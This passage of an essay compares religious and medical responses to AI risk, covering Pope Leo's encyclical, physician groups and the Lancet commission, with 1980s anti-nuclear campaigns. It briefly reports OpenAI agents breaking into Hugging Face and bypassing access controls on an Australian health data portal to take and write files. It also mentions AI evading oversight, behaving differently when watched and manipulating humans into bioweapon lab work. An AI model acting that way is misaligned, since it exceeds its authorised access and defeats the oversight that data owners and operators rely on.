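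Leo follows *Rerum Novarum* closely on work. He writes about people who lose their jobs to AI and about those who label its training data, moderate its content or mine the minerals for its chips. He recommends retraining and new kinds of taxation. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) objects that retraining suits small-scale unemployment and would be useless if companies automated as much work as they hope to. The objection is fair, though it depends on a forecast of widespread automation that Leo doesn't make.

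Leo's appeal to "disarm" AI was the phrase that drew the most attention. He says he wants to free AI from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he finds in business and in the contest for people's minds as well as among armies. An SSRC essay interprets this as giving up the wish to dominate, whether for geopolitical or commercial ends. At the launch on 25 May, Leo also said that "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk," according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

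Nobody can measure how much of a mentality a company has given up the way an inspector can count warheads. Leo comes closest to a policy when he calls for a shared international framework "to curb the technological arms race". He also accepts that prudence may sometimes require "a slower pace in adopting AI", but hospitals, schools and businesses could all adopt AI more slowly while AI companies went on training more capable models. The nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, named the activities that had to stop.

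### Machines that decide to kill

Leo uses just-war reasoning when he discusses weapons in the encyclical. He warns that AI may make it easier for governments to use force, which reflects the principle that force should be a last resort. He also wants to protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive, which follows from the rule of discrimination.

His main argument against autonomous weapons is that a moral decision requires conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person", and a machine has none of these. He concludes that nobody may entrust a machine with "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions".

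An armed drone that told soldiers from civilians more reliably than any pilot would do well on discrimination, and an army that used it might kill fewer civilians. Leo would still forbid the army to let the drone decide when to fire. A parent whose child died because of a tired pilot's mistake might find this hard to accept. The best defence of Leo's rule is probably that commaders will find it easy to blame the software if no person makes the decision. But a government could hold the commander responsible for whatever the drone does, as it could for a minefield. The rule then has to rest on the claim that letting a machine decide whether someone dies is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine is.

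The words "otherwise irreversible" could apply outside war. Many researchers fear that a government or company will give an AI system control that people cannot take back, and that decision would also be irreversible. Leo does not draw this conclusion, but a bishops' conference that wanted to write about loss of control could start from his rule without new doctrine.

### What Leo left out

The encyclical does not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", and it does not mention biological weapons. Transformer criticises Leo for not acknowledging the catastrophic risks that leading scientists see. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he would readily have forgiven the pope's conventional view of wage labour for the sake of an alliance against reckless companies. He considers the pope's silence about misaligned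 superintelligence a worse flaw, although he admits that much writing on AI ethics has the same gap.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* reported researchers' fear that AI could threaten the survival of humanity, and said it deserved serious attention. This passage appears in the discussion of war, next to the Second Vatican Council's call for a new attitude to war. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, told Transformer that the development of superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight".

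Popes write encyclicals to last for centuries, which is one reason to avoid predictions that could look foolish in five years. A reader commenting on Transformer's article similarly argued that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that warnings many people find hyperbolic may backfire. Pope Leo warns against "unfounded fears", a phrase that people on both sides could use because they disagree about which fears are unfounded.

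Caution explains only part of the silence. The American bishops faced the same difficulty in 1983 and solved it by separating binding principles from factual judgments that Catholics were free to dispute. Leo could have done that with extinction. The tradition he was writing in is probably a better explanation. Catholic social teaching grew out of disputes about wages, property and power, so someone applying it to AI will notice low-paid data workers and a handful of rich companies well before a system that resists its operators. The Church took up AI as an issue quickly, but it chose the parts that resembled its earlier concerns. If that tradition explains the choice, then fit with an institution's mission affects which parts of an issue it takes up.

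Leo's account of intelligence may also have contributed. He argues that AI only imitates some functions of the human mind, because it has no body and does not grow through love, work or responsibility. Many people who fear AI could accept that. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding what a game is, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without having a conscience. But a Catholic who is told that AI isn't truly intelligent may reasonably conclude that it can't be very dangerous, unless someone explains that the danger depends on what a system can do.

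### A guest from Anthropic

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. RSIS's *Religious authority and the global conversation on artificial intelligence and ethics* calls it very unusual for such an outsider, an atheist, to be there. It reports that, according to insiders, he was there to show that the pope seriously wanted to engage the wider world. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), Olah admitted that people in his industry are influenced by pride, ambition and the need to make money and keep up with competitors. He welcomed critics who are "outside those incentives" and willing to insist on safety.

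The Reagan administration also sent people to speak to the bishops in 1982, but they defended a policy and argued against the drafts. Olah praised the finished encyclical. His praise may mean that some AI researchers want outside pressure. It may also mean that the encyclical required little of Anthropic, since nothing in it would have stopped the company from training its next model. A reader commenting on Transformer's article asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical about data sovereignty and water or one demanding independent tests before any frontier model is released.

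### Other religious statements

Some of the clearest religious requests for limits came from American evangelicals, many of whose leaders had supported Reagan's nuclear policies. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in favour of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but against autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. The distinction matters to churches whose members include doctors and engineers, because it would not restrict the tools they use. The letter expressed the view of two prominent men, and no denomination voted on it. The Southern Baptist Convention voted on a resolution about AI in 2023, which urged leaders and developers to use great care but did not call for limits on what they might build.

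Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Benanti was among the religious signatories. Like the freeze, the proposal is a demand to stop a specific activity, and it fits in one sentence. But an adviser's signature does not commit the Vatican, and Leo did not repeat the demand the following May.

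Jewish and Muslim leaders had already joined a more general commitment in January 2023, when they signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. This Vatican-sponsored document, first issued in 2020, sets out principles of transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. Leaders of other religions, including Buddhists, Hindus and Shintoists, signed it at a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024. The choice of city suggests that the organisers felt they needed an image that AI could not supply, although the principles would apply to a bank's loan software as well as to a frontier model.

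The Vatican also hosted a conference in July 2026 that addressed AI and nuclear weapons together. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that Nobel laureates and other experts met there for three days and then issued a "Rome Declaration". They asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. A church that already opposes nuclear weapons can support such a treaty through bridging, the kind of alignment that requires the least of an audience, because the treaty is still about preventing a nuclear catastrophe.

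| Statement | Who stood behind it | Limit on developing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call (2020, later signatories to 2024) | Vatican, Jewish, Muslim and other leaders | None |
| *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) | Two Vatican departments | None specified, though it took extinction seriously |
| Letter to Trump (May 2025) | Two evangelical pastors | Against smarter-than-human systems that nobody can control |
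| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Individual signatories, some of them clergy | Ban until it is shown to be safe and has public support |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) | The pope | Curb the "arms race", with no activity named |
| Rome Declaration (July 2026) | Nobel laureates and other experts | Treaty on AI in nuclear weapons operations |

In this list, statements with more authority are less strict, and the most specific requests came from people who could speak only for themselves. Similarly, in 1982 Archbishop Hunthausen wanted the United States to disarm unilaterally, but the bishops as a body did not. Institutions have to find wording that many members can accept, and the facts about superintelligence are more disputed than the facts about missiles were.

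### Medicine's first line: a tool for clinics

The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that the technology assists doctors rather than replacing them. The policy in force when its delegates met in June 2026 supports using and paying for systems that improve patient care, population health and doctors' working lives, and that lower costs. The association wants regulators to base their oversight on a system's risk of harm and its benefit, considering its intended uses, the evidence for it, its level of automation and the conditions in which people use it.

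These criteria make sense for a program that reads mammograms. In principle, "risk of harm" could also cover a frontier model that helps someone make a weapon. But a frontier model has no single intended use, and some of its dangers appear before any doctor could buy it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A regulator who started from the AMA's list would examine products in clinics, but not the underlying models while they were still in a laboratory.

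In discussions of AI, "safety" can mean preventing harm to patients or preventing a catastrophe. In March 2026 the National Academy of Medicine (2026) launched an initiative called Patient Safety in the Era of AI. Its steering group included leaders from patient advocacy, health care, technology, policy and payment, and considered how AI could prevent harm in American health care. A hospital could follow all of such a group's recommendations and be no better protected against an engineered pandemic.

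On 1 October 2026 six physician organisations issued a joint statement on AI in healthcare, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The other five were the AMA, the American College of Surgeons and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, and obstetricians and gynaecologists. The statement was probably a response to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had said two days earlier that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". In 1982 the American College of Physicians had told its members that prevention was the only reasonable medical response to nuclear war. The 2026 statement concerned AI's place in medical care, a subject on which doctors have both expertise and a professional stake.

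Writers who accept the larger danger can still propose remedies that cover only health care. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion piece from November, urges Washington to listen to the companies' call for a slowdown and warns that people may soon use AI to create biological weapons. It then turns to hospital cybersecurity, citing the 2024 attack on the billing firm Change Healthcare, which affected about 193 million people. Its main proposal is a federal framework for AI in health care, with particular concern for chatbots that give mental health advice. Each step is reasonable, but a federal rule on chatbots would do nothing about a laboratory that trains a model able to design pathogens.

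### Medicine's second line: a danger to prevent

In May 2023, doctors warned in an analysis in the journal BMJ Global Health that AI may pose an existential threat to humanity. Some of them were members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reports that the doctors compared AI with the nuclear weapons of the 1980s. They urged health workers to raise the alarm even while some colleagues praised AI's benefits for medicine. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*, they wanted a moratorium on developing "self-improving artificial general intelligence".

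Much of their analysis dealt with more immediate harms. They feared that governments and others would use AI for surveillance and disinformation, that weapons would kill "at an industrial scale" without human supervision, and that people would lose their jobs. They could cite medical evidence about job loss, since researchers have long associated unemployment with poor health. They had no such evidence that a self-improving system would escape control, yet they asked for the strongest measure to address that risk.

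Two years later Richard Armitage, a British family doctor, wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025) that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat of general AI. This was his impression, and he later proposed to test it by surveying clinicians' awareness. Manifund's *AI risk literacy for clinicians* describes his plan, which also includes a teaching module and a newsletter and would cost $50,000 over eighteen months. If the survey goes ahead, it should also help to show whether AI risk fits the profession's mission, because it would record what doctors thought before anyone had campaigned much among them.

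The *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted its August 2025 issue, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, to the subject. It includes articles on how people in health care might think about human extinction and on why "extinction medicine" should be a specialty. A specialty would suit the kind of duty that medicine can reasonably accept here, in which some doctors study the danger on behalf of the rest. However, the articles express their contributors' opinions, which are not part of the AMA's policy on AI.

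The most prominent medical statement came in October 2026 from a commission set up by The Lancet. *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet”*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that the commission identified 17 connected threats to health up to 2100 and judged that only two could cause human extinction, nuclear war and the malicious or uncontrolled use of advanced AI. The commissioners described three ways AI could lead to disaster: helping people design and mass-produce biological weapons, catastrophic failures of autonomous weapons, and a permanent loss of oversight over superintelligence.

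The commission also estimated that preventing malicious AI would save 10.4 billion years of healthy life, compared with 23.1 billion for dealing with obesity and 13.8 billion for dealing with income inequality. The AI figure is too low to represent the full loss from extinction, which would be 320 billion years if eight billion people each lost forty healthy years. The commission presumably gave extinction a low probability or considered smaller disasters, and it stressed that the estimate is uncertain. A health minister who ranked threats by these estimates would start with obesity. She would put AI first only if she gave special weight to losses from which nobody can recover, which is an ethical judgment that can't be settled with data on disease.

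### Physicians for AI Safety

Armitage and two others founded Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. In a one-sentence statement, they ask the world to give preventing "severe harm from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Physicians, residents and medical students in any country may sign it. In a letter inviting a colleague to sign, Armitage named Ira Helfand, a veteran of the physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, as a signatory, but he did not say how many people had signed. Deaton (2026) published the letter in *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on an Iowa political blog.

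Deaton also wrote that the group made its statement "with six prominent physician organizations". Deaton seems to have confused it with the six organisations' joint statement of 1 October, whose title concerns AI in health care. In the letter, Armitage mentions no organisations and asks for individual signatures. The mistake makes six large medical bodies appear to have taken up AI risk, when there is no sign that they did. Deaton also presents the new group as part of the doctors' reaction to Kennedy, who spoke on 29 September. But Armitage attributed the timing to an event five days earlier, when the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got past the access controls on a government health data portal, taken files that were not public and written others to the server, and that the company had noticed only weeks later.

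The sentence resembles one that many AI researchers and company heads signed in May 2023, which asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The doctors replaced "extinction" with "severe harm". The change makes the sentence easier to sign, since a doctor who finds extinction far-fetched may still fear an engineered virus. It also makes the sentence vaguer, because a chatbot that fails to recognise a suicidal patient also causes severe harm. Armitage says the sentence is deliberately brief so that people can sign it without endorsing a forecast or a policy. In this respect it is closer to the AMA's 1981 promise of education than to the nuclear freeze.

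The Australian case may help the group more than its wording does. A health data portal is closer to doctors' work than Hugging Face was, although nobody reported harm to patients.

Every doctor has a duty of prevention, but several of those who applied it to AI had already applied it to nuclear war. Members of the anti-nuclear movement helped write the 2023 paper, and a veteran of the movement signed the 2026 statement. The founders also launched their group in the month when AI researchers' warnings were most prominent. The overlap in people and the timing match the explanations based on leaders and perceived danger at least as well as the one based on fit with medicine's mission.

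### The prevention argument, step by step

The doctors' argument about nuclear war began with their duty to protect life and health, which applies equally to AI. The rest of the argument depended on the catastrophe being possible. Doctors in 1982 could take that for granted, because nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb would explode. With AI, someone first has to show that a system could help kill large numbers of people or could escape control.

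People in medicine and related sciences know a good deal about biological weapons. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares making a dangerous virus to building with Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and he thinks failure is more likely than success. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a clever enough system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. Microbiologists' expertise equips them to judge Xing's point but not Larsen's, which requires knowledge of AI.

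The next step in the argument is that no health system could treat all the casualties. If an engineered virus infected a tenth of Americans within three months and 2 percent of them needed ten days of intensive care, there would be about 680,000 such patients, or about 75,000 at any one time if cases were spread evenly. The country has roughly 100,000 intensive-care beds, most of them normally occupied, so hospitals would have to turn people away. The shortage would be worse at the peak of a real epidemic. Doctors can make this calculation as confidently as the College of Physicians made its calculation for Detroit, but they cannot say how much AI has raised the chance of such a virus.

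The claim that prevention is the only medical response is less true of a pandemic than it was of nuclear war. Hospitals would still be standing, and scientists could develop a vaccine while the virus was spreading. In this respect, an engineered pandemic is partly like the radiation accidents that the College of Physicians had urged doctors to train for. Doctors who take the risk seriously should therefore prepare for such a pandemic as well as try to prevent it, and some of that preparation would also help against natural diseases.

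The medical argument for prevention is valid but almost trivial when applied to loss of control. If a system killed everyone, doctors could treat nobody, so prevention would be the only response by definition. If it took away people's power without injuring them, there would be no patients. In either case, medical knowledge adds nothing to what computer scientists have said. It also gives doctors no special way to settle the disagreement between two people quoted by Scripps News. Nate Soares thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies, and Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, replies that a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove.

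The conclusion that prevention is medical work does not settle which measures would be effective. Doctors may be better placed to judge this than they were in 1982, at least on one proposal. They had no experience of arms control, but they know a lot about products that can cure or kill people. A company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown regulators evidence from trials, and the burden of proof is on the company. A medical association could ask for the same rule for frontier AI without predicting whether or when disaster will come, and its members would be arguing from a system they work with every day.

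The comparison has limits. A drug trial measures effects that doctors have defined in advance, whereas the worst thing an AI system might do could be something nobody thought to test. Unlike a drug, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being watched. A rule about sales would come too late for a model that does damage during testing. A moratorium goes much further than a demand for trials. To support one, as the authors did in 2023, doctors would need to know whether other countries would keep to it and how many patients would miss a cure because of the delay. They can't estimate the number of patients without knowing what AI would discover.

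### Just war and stewardship

Just-war tests are as hard to apply to losing control of AI as to an accidental nuclear war, because nobody intends the harm. But companies deliberately train more capable systems, and just-war doctrine may be more useful for judging the reason they often give for doing so.

Some argue that AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should lead its development rather than leave it to careless ones. The case for deterrence is similar, in that a person accepts something dangerous because giving it up alone would leave the danger with someone worse. The American bishops did not reject that reasoning in 1983, but they attached conditions, each of which has a rough counterpart in AI. A company would have to build frontier systems only to keep worse developers from dominating, not for profit or glory. It would have to seek only enough capability for that purpose, not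 superiority. Its work would also have to bring an agreement on limits closer.

A company that sells its models, races for first place and measures itself against its rivals would struggle to meet the first two conditions. It could do better on the third, since Anthropic's head has asked for coordination across the industry and between countries. Leo's appeal to disarm AI is close to the second condition, because he asks people to give up the wish to dominate. No church seems to have applied the 1983 conditions to AI companies. A defender of the companies could object that falling behind in AI is riskier than having fewer missiles than the enemy, since a country needs only enough missiles to retaliate. Whether that is true is a factual question. Still, a bishop could ask a company about the three conditions and learn something from its answers, as the committee did when it asked the Reagan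 administration about its targets.

Stewardship seems to suit the risk of extinction better, because it also covers carelessness. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, however, Leo discusses the environment mainly to ask for technology that damages it less, and that damage is a smaller harm than extinction. People can measure the water and electricity that a data centre uses, and Leo's predecessor had already developed at length the teaching that applies to them.

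A church could reach the larger conclusion only if it accepted that a trustee may not gamble with the whole estate and believed that the danger was more than a bare possibility. It would not have to settle which expert is right. If a trustee's advisers disagreed about whether an investment might wipe out an orphan's inheritance, most people would expect him to wait until he knew more, even if several of the advisers were calm.

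A Christian who favours pressing ahead with AI can answer with the parable of the talents from the Gospel of Matthew. A master leaves money with three servants. Two trade with it and double it, but the third is afraid of losing his share and buries it, and the master condemns him. On this reading, a steward who refuses a technology that could cure diseases also fails in his duty. This is a good argument against rejecting AI altogether, but hardly any of the religious statements propose that. It helps much less with superintelligence, because the servants could have earned back money lost in a bad trade, while a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible.
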